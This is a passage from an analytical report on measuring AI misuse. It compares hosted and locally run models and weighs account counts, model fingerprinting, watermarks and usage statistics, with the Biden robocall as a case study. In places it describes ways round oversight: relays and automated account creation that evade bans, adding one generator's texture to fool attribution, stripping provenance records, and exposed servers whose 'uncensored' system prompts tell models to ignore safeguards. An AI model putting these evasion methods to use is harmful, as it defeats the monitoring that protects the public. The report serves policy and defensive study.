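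The study's main trend has a similar weakness. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The proportion of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, although they also saw more users who had already entered a network asking for help inside it. The score depends partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could affect both which accounts the company finds and how it scores them.

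Adding the 832 to the cases in Anthropic's other reports would also be wrong. The study includes an espionage campaign that the company had already disclosed in November 2025, and the period it covers overlaps with that of the September 2026 report by about four months. Verizon, the telecoms company, repeats some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. A count of incidents across all these publications could easily include the same one two or three times.

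### Why accounts are a poor unit

Guru and colleagues often write "832 actors" as shorthand for 832 accounts, but accounts and people frequently don't correspond one-to-one.

One way to break the link between an account and a person is to pool accounts. Someone connects many accounts to a relay, a server that forwards each user's request through whichever account is available. The AI company may then see one person's work scattered over dozens of accounts, and many people's work mixed in each account. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-linked hackers using relay software to share accounts and costs across several AI companies' services. It also found an attempt to use a program that creates paid accounts automatically. Such a program fills in the registration form, passes the test meant to stop bots, completes the text-message check and then cancels the subscription. These accounts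 cost little, so losing one to a ban hardly matters.

Other people sell access through a relay to customers who may live in countries the AI company doesn't serve. The company sees only the relay owner's accounts. Anthropic found a single account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour using it to draft a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus.

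Counting accounts can therefore overstate or understate the number of actors. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh producing fake news through 29 accounts. Suppose twelve of the reseller's customers were also misusing Claude through the reseller's one account. Together, the two cases would involve 30 accounts and 13 actors. The fake-news producer would be responsible for 97% of the misuse if measured by accounts, but 8% if measured by actors.

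Some misusers also have accounts that they use for harmless work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was developing attack drones, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. People with stolen credentials send their requests through an innocent customer's account, and one hacker wrote a tool that switched between stolen credentials so that malicious requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests.

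The largest numbers come from what Anthropic calls illicit distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. The company attributes one such campaign to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The number of accounts therefore doesn't show how many actors were involved.

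Counting messages instead of accounts would not solve the problem. The dating studio generated about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, while five of the distillation campaigns in the same report add up to almost 190 million exchanges, over periods ranging from two weeks to three months. Counted by message, nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's report would be companies copying its models, and spying, fraud and propaganda would make up a very small share.

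Companies can make their counts more accurate by grouping related accounts first. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation rather than banning them one at a time, and it can require proof of identity. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that AI companies look for the network traces left by services that bundle accounts. But even perfect grouping would not make account counts suitable for comparing hosted with local misuse, because a person running a model at home has no account to count.

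Resale also means that users may not know which model they used. Anthropic found a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' credentials. Anthropic also reports that in one ten-day period Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if they were Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected users. One of those users could honestly tell the police that Kimi or DeepSeek had written something that Claude wrote. The misuse would still count as hosted, with the Chinese company acting as a wrapper around Claude.

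### What hosted companies learn about local models

People who misuse a hosted service sometimes reveal that they use other models too, for example by pasting in another model's output, asking for help connecting two systems or uploading an internal document that describes their methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the use of several models as a growing pattern among the people OpenAI banned.

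Most such clues don't show where the other model ran. The same report describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for another model. That model could have run on a commercial video service or on a desktop computer. A company usually can't trace a prompt after it leaves its service.

A few cases clearly involved both hosted and local models. Anthropic banned a Chinese military researcher who was using Claude to build software for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences. The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and had connected the software to it. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a mass-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran entirely on the customer's premises with local models, so closing the consultant's account interrupted further design work but did not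 stop the system.

Both actors used a hosted model to develop software that then worked with a local one. This may make sense for anyone who wants the best available coding model during development and no outside monitoring afterwards. Two cases can't establish that this is common, but they show that a company can report a project as hosted misuse when its most harmful part happens where the company can't observe it.

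OpenAI can see from its logs what people do on its service, but rarely why they chose it or what they do elsewhere. It got a glimpse of wider activity when a user connected with Chinese law enforcement uploaded reports on covert "cyber special operations" that mentioned locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. When OpenAI later caught other Chinese operators using ChatGPT, it called their choice of an American model ironic and said it could not tell why they had made it.

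A company that hosts models can learn about local use only from people who also use its service. Suppose 600 people misuse only hosted models, 100 misuse both kinds and 300 misuse only local ones. A company that ran every hosted service, caught every misuser and always recognised signs of local use would find that 100 of its 700 offenders, or 14%, also used local models. The true share is 400 of all 1,000 misusers, or 40%. If the local-only group grew from 300 to 3,000, the true share would rise to 84%, but the company would still find 14%.

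Real companies get a much less accurate picture than this, since they catch only some offenders, and most offenders have no reason to mention their other tools. These glimpses show only that at least some people who misuse hosted services also run models locally, so any account of their activity based on one company's logs is incomplete.

### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report could reduce the selection problem, because companies would no longer be free to publish only their most interesting cases. US law already requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Broader incident-reporting rules in the EU and California are aimed at more serious and rarer events than most of the misuse described here.

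Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A failed propaganda campaign or a small fraud would normally not qualify. Article 55 does not specifically require the developer to record whether the model ran on a hosted service or on a private machine.

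California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Under the law as enacted, reports must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could mention in the description that someone had run a downloaded copy, but the law doesn't specifically require this.

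Both laws place the duty on the developer, who can't see how people use downloaded copies. When investigators can't tell which model produced a fake video or a piece of malicious code, they also don't know which developer to ask.

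## Can an output show which model made it?

Sometimes investigators have no logs and no suspect, only a picture, a recording or a piece of text. They can examine it for a fingerprint, which is an unintentional statistical trace that a model leaves in its outputs, or for something added on purpose, such as a watermark or a record attached to the file. In the laboratory, researchers can now often identify the model. Real cases are harder because people edit and compress the files they share. Even when investigators identify the model correctly, they may not be able to tell whether it was hosted or run locally.

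### How a classifier learns a fingerprint

Forensic analysts were matching photographs to cameras before generative AI existed. They use the faint pattern of noise that tiny flaws in a camera's sensor leave in every photograph. In 2019 Yu, Davis and Fritz showed that images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading type of image generator, also carry traces distinct enough to tell one model from another. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) describes further work that found consistent artefacts in the frequencies of GAN images, meaning their patterns of coarse and fine detail.

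In the basic method, researchers collect images from models they know, so each image has a correct label. They turn each image into features, which are numbers that describe it, or let a neural network learn its own features from the pixels. They then train a classifier by adjusting it until its predictions match the labels. Finally, they test it on images they held back, because a classifier that had only memorised its training images would look accurate if tested on them.

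Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a small neural network on 750 images from each of 25 recent generators and tested it on another 400 from each. All 25 generators were given the same captions, so the network could not tell them apart by subject matter. The program cuts each image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, or 256 squares for a typical 1,024 by 1,024 image. The network scores every square against all 25 generators, and the program averages those scores to pick a generator for the whole image.

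It named the right generator for 98.9% of the test images, compared with 62% for the best earlier method tested and 4% for random guessing. A second version, trained and tested on 27 generators, including closed commercial ones, was right 95% of the time. Other researchers had collected the images for that version online, in varying sizes and with unknown settings.

To find out which features the network relied on, Livne and colleagues filtered the images. Accuracy held up when they removed the broad shapes and gradual changes of colour, but collapsed when they removed the fine texture. They then added the fine texture from one generator's image to a real photograph. The stronger they made the texture, the more often the network attributed the image to that generator, even when they used a plain grey background instead of a photograph. So the fingerprint is mostly in detail that viewers don't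 notice. The experiment also suggests that someone could mislead investigators by adding one generator's texture to another generator's image, which could displace the original fingerprint. Livne and colleagues did not test the network against people trying to fool it.

### Fingerprints in speech and text

The method for speech is much the same. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptible or Not?*, used ten speech generators to produce versions of 2,500 recorded sentences from ten speakers, with each generator covering every sentence, for a total of 25,000 clips. The best of their three classifiers identified the right generator for 99.7% of test clips that resembled its training material, about 92% of clips from speakers not in that material, and 86% of clips based on a different collection of recordings.

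In text, the evidence is in the choice of words and punctuation. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, adapted one language model separately to imitate each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). Given a new passage, their program calculates how probable each word would be if a given family had written it, and picks the family that best fits the passage. It limits each word's influence so that one odd word can't decide the result. After training on about 150,000 short texts, it identified the correct family for 99.7% of similar ones.

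Some general-purpose models can identify which company's model wrote a text, without special training for the task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. They gave each text to a model and asked what had written it, with no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight companies, it was right only 35% of the time, which was still the best result of the five models tested.

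The models also explained their answers, and some of the clues were mundane. GPT tends to hedge and to leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini uses stock phrases and invents quotations in its news articles. A user could easily remove such clues by rewriting the text, perhaps with another model.

### When the file or the model changes

Sharing an image usually alters it, since websites shrink and compress uploads and people crop images or take screenshots. Livne and colleagues trained a second version of their network on a mixture of clean and degraded images. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 98.0%, and declined gradually under compression, blurring, resizing and cropping, with heavy blur the most damaging. However, each training image had at most one kind of damage, while a shared image can have several, such as when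 someone takes a screenshot of a cropped and compressed image.

Speech fingerprints can be more fragile. Li and colleagues rounded each clip's sound wave to a lower precision and added a little noise. Most of their 20 listeners could not hear the difference, but one classifier's accuracy fell by 30% and another's by 48%. Telephone calls and messaging apps also alter sound, even when no one is trying to hide its source.

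Changing a model can make its output as hard to trace as changing the output file does. Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models*, used classifiers to tell four speech systems apart. The classifiers initially scored 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false identifications. Fine-tuning the systems (training them a little further) on 500 recordings of a new speaker lowered the score to between 0.34 and 0.66, depending on the features and on which earlier versions of the systems the classifier had as examples. Replacing the vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave, lowered the score to between 0.55 and 0.63.

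The fine-tuning result matters because some voice-cloning tools work by fine-tuning a model. When Pîrlogeanu and colleagues gave the classifier examples from the fine-tuned systems, the score returned to 0.99. But an investigator is unlikely to have such examples from a private copy that an offender fine-tuned at home.

A classifier can also become much less accurate when developers update their models, even if nobody tries to evade it. Ko and colleagues trained their classifier on text from the oldest version of each model in their collection and tested it on text from newer versions. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 84.3%, and to 74.3% when the texts were also of an unfamiliar kind, such as patents instead of news. Unfamiliar kinds of text alone lowered accuracy only to 98.0%, so the new versions were the main problem.

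### Models missing from the training set

A simple classifier always picks one of the models it was trained to recognize, even when none of them made the output. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) notes that most image attribution methods can identify only the generators included in their training, and typically need retraining when a new one appears.

Ko and colleagues tested which of three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini) other companies' models most resembled. Their program matched 85% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude, so an investigator who used it to identify the source of those texts would have wrongly blamed Anthropic for most of them. When Desai and colleagues let Claude Fable 5.2 name any developer, it correctly named Moonshot for 77% of texts from the same model.

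One remedy is to let the classifier answer "unknown" when its confidence is low. Livne and colleagues trained their network on 17 generators and tested it on those and ten others. It averaged 0.875 on a scale that rewards both naming the known generators and rejecting the unknown ones, where 1 is perfect. It did worst on fine-tuned versions of generators it was trained on, which it confidently mistook for related models. This mistake may not affect an investigation much if both models are open-weight, but it matters more for a family such as Flux, which has both open-weight and closed models.

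Researchers can also add new generators later. With ten labelled images from each of nine other generators, Livne and colleagues reached 72% accuracy in seconds. That accuracy is useful for a tentative lead, but someone must still know that the new generator exists and obtain images from it. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) notes that many earlier tests with unknown generators used GANs, which are easier to tell apart than modern commercial systems.

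The newest open-weight text models cause a different problem, because their output can be mistaken for a closed model's. The three best models that Desai and colleagues tested attributed at least 89% of the texts from Kimi K3 and from Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think the reason may be distillation from Claude. An analyst who sorted texts into closed and open-weight models would count almost all of those from Kimi K3 as closed, and would then probably count them as hosted without checking.

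### Watermarks, signed records and metadata

Companies can make their models' outputs easier to identify. Google's SynthID makes small changes to an image's pixels as the model generates it. People can't see these changes, but Google's detector can, often even after the image is cropped or compressed. SynthID works similarly for sound and text, and the text version slightly shifts the model's choice of words.

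A service can also attach a signed provenance record to an image it creates. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The record can include the date and the tool used. The service calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the exact contents of the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature against the service's public certificate. The check fails if someone has altered the image or the record. But the whole record is easy to remove, and a screenshot doesn't include it.

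Some software also writes unsigned metadata into files. Popular programs such as ComfyUI and AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, which run Stable Diffusion and related image models, normally save the prompt or the whole sequence of steps in each image file. The metadata may include the name of the model, any LoRAs and the random number that started the process. This can be better evidence than a fingerprint, because it may let an investigator reproduce the image. The metadata also suggests that the user ran the model directly, but the program may have been on a rented server, and anyone can edit or delete the text.

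Open-weight models are much harder to mark reliably. Tse and colleagues point out that a hosted provider can add watermarks and credentials as the model runs, while a local user can skip that step. A developer can instead train a model so that its weights produce the watermark. According to Casper and colleagues, current watermarks of this kind can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models or storing the weights at lower precision. They found no mention of methods for tracing models in the technical reports on popular open-weight models, though some developers may use them without saying so.

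A valid mark from a company that offers its model only as a hosted service is good evidence that the image passed through that service. It does not prove that the service created the image, since someone could make one with a local model and then upload it to a hosted editor that adds its own mark. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that the model was local.

A missing mark is strong evidence that an image was made locally only when nearly every hosted service marks its outputs and the marks nearly always survive. Suppose an investigator receives 500 hosted images and 500 local ones, and no local image carries a company's mark. If 20% of the hosted images still have a readable mark, the investigator can identify 100 images as hosted. The other 900 consist of 400 hosted images and 500 local ones, so an unmarked image has a 56% chance of being local, only slightly above the 50% chance before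 checking for a mark. If 90% of the hosted images kept their marks, only 50 would be unmarked, and an unmarked image would have a 91% chance of being local.

### Naming a model does not locate it

Even a classifier that always identified the right model would leave many cases unresolved, because an open-weight model can run on a hosted service or on a user's own machine. Analysts have traced images in a Russian influence campaign to a model, and the same limit applies there.

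Copies of the same model might still leave different traces if one website always used an unusual setting or compressed its images in a particular way. Livne and colleagues could not separate the effect of a model's weights from that of settings such as the number of generation steps, and left this for future work. Without a reliable trace of this kind, investigators need other evidence of where the model ran, such as account records or files on a seized computer.

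Identifying only the company can also mislead. OpenAI makes both closed GPT models and the open-weight gpt-oss models, so a text from an OpenAI model did not necessarily come from a hosted service. Classifiers are much worse at identifying the exact model than the company. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Its usual mistake was to name an older model from the same company.

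An analyst could report three groups: closed models, open-weight models and unidentified models. If 100 images were split 40, 45 and 15 across these groups, the hosted share would be at least 40%. It would be unknown whether the other 60 images came from hosted or locally run models, even if the classifier was highly confident about the 45 open-weight ones.

### Correcting a share for classifier errors

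Suppose an imperfect classifier sorts 1,000 images into hosted and local ones, and flags 400 as hosted. The true hosted share may not be 40%, because some of the 400 are local and some of the other 600 are hosted.

The correction needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the fraction of hosted images that the classifier correctly flags as hosted, and specificity is the fraction of local images that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged images are the hosted ones it caught plus the local ones it got wrong:

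measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 flags 400 of 1,000 images as hosted, the true hosted share is (0.4 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 29%. That is about 286 images, of which the classifier flags 257. It also wrongly flags 143 of the 714 local images. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

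The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which images were mislabeled. In this example, about 36% of the flagged images came from local models, so a flag alone would be poor evidence that a particular hosted service made an image. The corrected share also covers only the 1,000 images in the set and leaves out cases that nobody detected.

The result depends heavily on the error rates. All the rows below start from the same 40%.

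| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected hosted share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0% |

If the specificity were 0.5, the formula would give a negative share, which is impossible, so the analyst would know that the error rates were wrong or the sample was too small. The correction also increases random error. In a sample of 100 images, the measured 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 increases this to about 14.

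Error rates from a laboratory test would probably place a classifier near the top row, but it could belong several rows lower on text from new model versions, compressed files or private fine-tunes. Specificity also depends on which models people are using. If used to separate closed from open-weight models, the classifiers that Desai and colleagues tested would have a specificity of at most 11% on texts from Kimi K3. They did much better on the older Kimi K2.5, whose texts one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly attributed to Moonshot 93% of the time. If offenders switched from the old version to the new one, the measured hosted share would rise even though nobody had moved to a hosted service.

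A better approach is to measure the error rates on real cases whose source is known from other evidence. The local examples could be images found on a seized computer beside the software that made them, and the hosted ones could be outputs in a company's abuse logs. Even these cases would probably make the classifier look somewhat more accurate than it is, because cases that investigators can solve in other ways may be easier to classify than the rest. When analysts can't measure the error rates, they can report a range of shares, as with an unknown detection ratio.

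### The robocall that imitated Joe Biden

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their votes for November. Analysts named the probable voice service within days, and the man who made the recording later confirmed that he had used it. This is a rare case in which an attribution based on the audio can be checked against other evidence.

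The first attempt to identify the model behind the fake Biden recording failed. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* that Bloomberg News obtained the recording from the state's attorney general and ran it through several detection tools. One was a classifier meant to recognise output from ElevenLabs, made by the company itself, which offers voice cloning as a hosted service. The classifier gave a 2% likelihood that the recording was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Other tools classified the voice as fake but could not identify the technology used to make it.

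The phone line probably interfered with detection. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel wrote that the classifier could detect the company's audio only in the original file, and analysts had only recordings of the call.

Pindrop, a company that sells tools for detecting voice fraud, had more success. Its chief executive describes the analysis in a post on the company's website (Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*). The software removed silence and noise from the 39-second clip and reduced it to the quality of a normal phone call. It then divided the clip into 155 quarter-second segments and extracted features from each. A neural network converted the features into what Pindrop calls a "fakeprint", which the software compared with examples from 122 speech generators.

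Pindrop reported a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using similar components", so a related system might have left the same trace. Pindrop also has a product to sell, and its post gives no error rate for phone recordings. ElevenLabs' own classifier scored the audio at 2% before Pindrop cleaned it up and 84% afterwards, so an investigator who stopped after the first test would have ruled out the right service.

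PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, also ran the recording through four detectors in 2024. Other experts were wary of such tools, and one whom PolitiFact consulted said no audio detector was reliable enough to recommend.

ElevenLabs had records of its customers, which Pindrop lacked. According to Murphy and colleagues, a person familiar with the matter said ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings, investigated and suspended the user who had created the audio. The company said it could not comment on specific incidents.

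Public confirmation came four weeks later, when Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told reporters that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Associated Press' *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024) reports that he was surprised to learn that someone had used the recording to discourage people from voting. In NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), Carpenter demonstrated how he had used ElevenLabs and said the job had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1. He provided what he said was the original file, which was longer and clearer than the recording of the call. He also showed that ElevenLabs had closed his account because of "unusual activity", and said this had happened days after the first news reports.

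This evidence is much stronger than the fingerprint alone. Carpenter could have learned the name ElevenLabs from the news, but the file, the closed account and records of $150 in payments all fit his story. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, later accepted that he had used ElevenLabs, but its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) cites Pindrop and NBC News for this. It does not cite ElevenLabs' logs, which would have been the most direct proof and have not become public.

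Investigators found Kramer by tracing the calls through the phone network, without needing to identify the voice service. The trail led from a carrier called Lingo Telecom to Life Corp., then to a related business, Voice Broadcasting, which had made 9,581 calls for him. Life's answer to the FCC's subpoena is dated February 7, more than two weeks before Carpenter spoke publicly. The FCC then obtained the emails in which Kramer had sent Carpenter the script and received two versions of the audio a little over an hour later. It fined Kramer $6 million for using a false caller ID. If Carpenter had made the voice with a model on his own laptop, the same phone records would still have led to Kramer, but there would have been no ElevenLabs account to suspend.

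## What do usage, download and server counts add?

Analysts can also estimate the hosted share without counting incidents. They estimate how much AI use of each kind exists, then multiply by how often each kind is misuse. If *u* is the fraction of all use that is hosted, and *k* is the misuse rate of local use divided by the misuse rate of hosted use, then

hosted share of misuse = *u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*k*)

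If 95% of use is hosted and misuse rates are equal for hosted and local use (*k* = 1), 95% of misuse is hosted. If local use is 20 times as likely to be misuse, the hosted share falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 20), or about 49%.

| Misuse ratio *k* | Hosted share of misuse if 80% of use is hosted | If 95% is | If 99% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 44% | 79% | 95% |
| 20 | 17% | 49% | 83% |
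| 100 | 4% | 16% | 50% |

This has the same form as the correction for unequal detection, but the analyst needs to know *u* and *k* rather than how likely anyone is to notice an incident. Companies and researchers have published figures that bear on *u*, mostly for hosted use, but nobody has measured *k*.

### Users of hosted and local models

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users as of September 2026. Total hosted use must be larger, since other companies also have users, but adding up the companies' figures would count many people more than once.

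No comparable figure exists for local use. The closest comes from Ollama, whose software downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own computer. Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026) claims 8.9 million developers but doesn't explain how the company counts them or over what period. Compared with OpenAI's figure, that would put 99.3% of users on hosted services, and local users would have to misuse AI about 135 times as often as hosted users to account for half of all misuse.

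That calculation is very rough. Ollama also sells a cloud service, so some of its developers are hosted users, and some surely also use ChatGPT. But people run models locally with many other programs too. If the true number of local users were 89 million, ten times Ollama's figure, the hosted share of users would be 93% and the break-even ratio would drop to about 13. Ollama's figure is also little help with sexual images, because people who generate images locally mostly use other software, such as ComfyUI.

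Surveys of developers don't settle the matter either. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, surveyed 1,494 developers adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. The results do not separate developers who ran an open model themselves from those who paid a company to run it.

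### Why downloads count neither users nor runs

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face and put their total downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts every request for certain files as a download. By default these include a small settings file, and a request that only asks about the file without fetching it also counts. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says the figures "are not deduplicated by user". An automated test that requests a model once an hour would therefore produce 720 downloads in a 30-day month, even if nobody typed a prompt.

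Other practices lower the count. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and people also get models from other sites. Hugging Face can't tell how often a model runs after someone downloads it, or whether it runs at all. A downloaded model also may not run locally, since the copy may go straight to a commercial data centre.

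Researchers can remove some of the duplication. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which go back to June 2020, because the public figures are less precise. But even a perfect count of downloaders would not show how much each one used the model.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge most of these problems but argue that the overall trends still hold because other measures of use move the same way. That seems reasonable for questions such as whether Chinese models are gaining on American ones, but less so for questions about amounts. For example, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, far more than any other family, while DeepSeek led in traffic on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models.

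The size of the downloaded models is more informative. About 75% of downloads were for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (individual weights), many of which can run on a home computer. Much open-weight use could therefore be local, although automated tests inflate the download counts of small models the most. Lambert and Brand left out image generators, and the same caution applies to download counts for models that depict real people.

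### Open-weight tokens on a hosted service

OpenRouter publishes some of the most detailed figures on which models people use, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. *State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) puts their share at 78% for the week of November 23, 2026. Their share has also risen on a similar service run by the software company Vercel, where they processed 56% of tokens in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

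All of OpenRouter's traffic is hosted use, because the companies that receive the requests run the models on their own servers. Counting open-weight models as local would wrongly put the hosted share at 22%.

OpenRouter's figures could not reveal a shift to local models, because someone who leaves the service to run a model at home disappears from the data. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes this objection to the 2025 study, which had reported that small models, the easiest for people to run themselves, were losing share. The objection is sound, though Mozilla.ai has a commercial reason to raise it because it has a product for tracking local use.

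OpenRouter also covers only part of the hosted market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day just for models its customers had customised. That is more than 280 trillion a week, compared with 250 trillion for all of OpenRouter in the last full week of November. Lambert calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

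Token counts are also a poor guide to how many people use a service. In November 2026, what OpenRouter classifies as agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, accounted for 79% of its tokens but 21% of its requests. In October the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, 24 times as many as a human one, mostly because agents keep sending earlier instructions and files back to the model. A scam email might take a few hundred tokens, so one request from a harmless coding agent could use more tokens than a hundred scam emails.

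Measuring usage by spending instead of tokens can reverse the ranking. Closed models handled less than a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens that November but accounted for nearly three-quarters of customers' spending, because they cost much more per token.

### Guessing how often use is misuse

The misuse ratio *k* compares two rates, and both are hard to measure. A hosted company could divide the accounts it banned by the accounts it has, but that would give the rate of detected misuse, which is again subject to the problem of unequal detection. For local models there is no list of accounts. Usage records don't provide the rates either. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of requests, only to details such as their length and timing, plus topic labels for a small sample. A label such as "programming" would cover both a school project and malware.

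Researchers do have evidence about why people choose local models. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models at home, and closely read 134 of them along with many of the replies. Members wanted privacy, a model that no company could change or withdraw, and the chance to experiment. Some also wanted to escape what they regarded as censorship.

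This last motive is a reason to think *k* is above 1, because people refused by a hosted service have an incentive to move to a model that won't refuse. But hosted models also refuse harmless requests, and members of a public hobby forum may not resemble offenders. There are also reasons to think *k* is lower. Lee and colleagues found that the steep learning curve put people off, which probably excludes many casual misusers, and companies that run models locally to protect their data have little reason to misuse them.

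If 90% to 99% of use is hosted and the ratio *k* is between 1 and 50, the hosted share of misuse could be anywhere from 15% to 99%. The ratio surely also varies between harms. It could be high for sexual images of children, which hosted services try hard to block, and close to 1 for fraudulent letters that look like ordinary business correspondence.

The method is more useful for testing claims than for producing an estimate. Someone who accepts that 99% of use is hosted but says that most misuse is local must believe that *k* is above 99, and can be asked to defend that figure.

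### The scan of exposed servers

Some machines that run open-weight models are visible from the internet. By default, Ollama answers requests only from the computer it is installed on, but an owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys scanned for machines set up this way. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

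Most of these hosts were not stable services. The scanners saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 stayed reachable and produced most of the 7.23 million observations. The total therefore overstates how many machines a stranger could have used on a given day. NewMaxx (2026) reports that the security company Cyera later put the number of exposed Ollama servers even higher, at roughly 300,000 in May 2026. The difference could reflect growth, a different method or both.

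Many of the 175,108 hosts were rented machines rather than home computers, so they were not local in the strict sense. When SentinelLABS grouped the hosts by type of network, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks. The researchers could not classify about one in six.

At least 201 hosts, or about 0.1%, had a standard "uncensored" system prompt, standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could read only the prompts that servers disclosed. The count would also miss models retrained to stop refusing, since those need no special prompt.

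A news account of the same research (Dawan Africa, 2026) reports that the researchers could see system prompts in roughly a quarter of deployments and judged that about 7.5% of those could enable harm such as scams, harassment or data theft. The share of all deployments would be about 1.9% if none of the hidden prompts were harmful, and about 77% if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but the visible quarter may not be typical of the rest.

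Even an exact percentage would describe how owners had configured their machines, not what anyone did with them. Someone could use a server with its safeguards removed to write fiction, or one with a standard prompt to write phishing emails. The scan also did not measure how much people used the models, so it can't support the claim by SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade that AI use is like an iceberg, with regulated platforms as the small visible part.

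The scan also missed every machine that kept the default setting. Even if each exposed host had belonged to a different one of Ollama's 8.9 million developers, the scan would have covered only 2% of them. An offender who runs a model at home to avoid attention has no reason to open it to the internet, so the exposed hosts probably underrepresent careful offenders.

### Attackers on other people's servers

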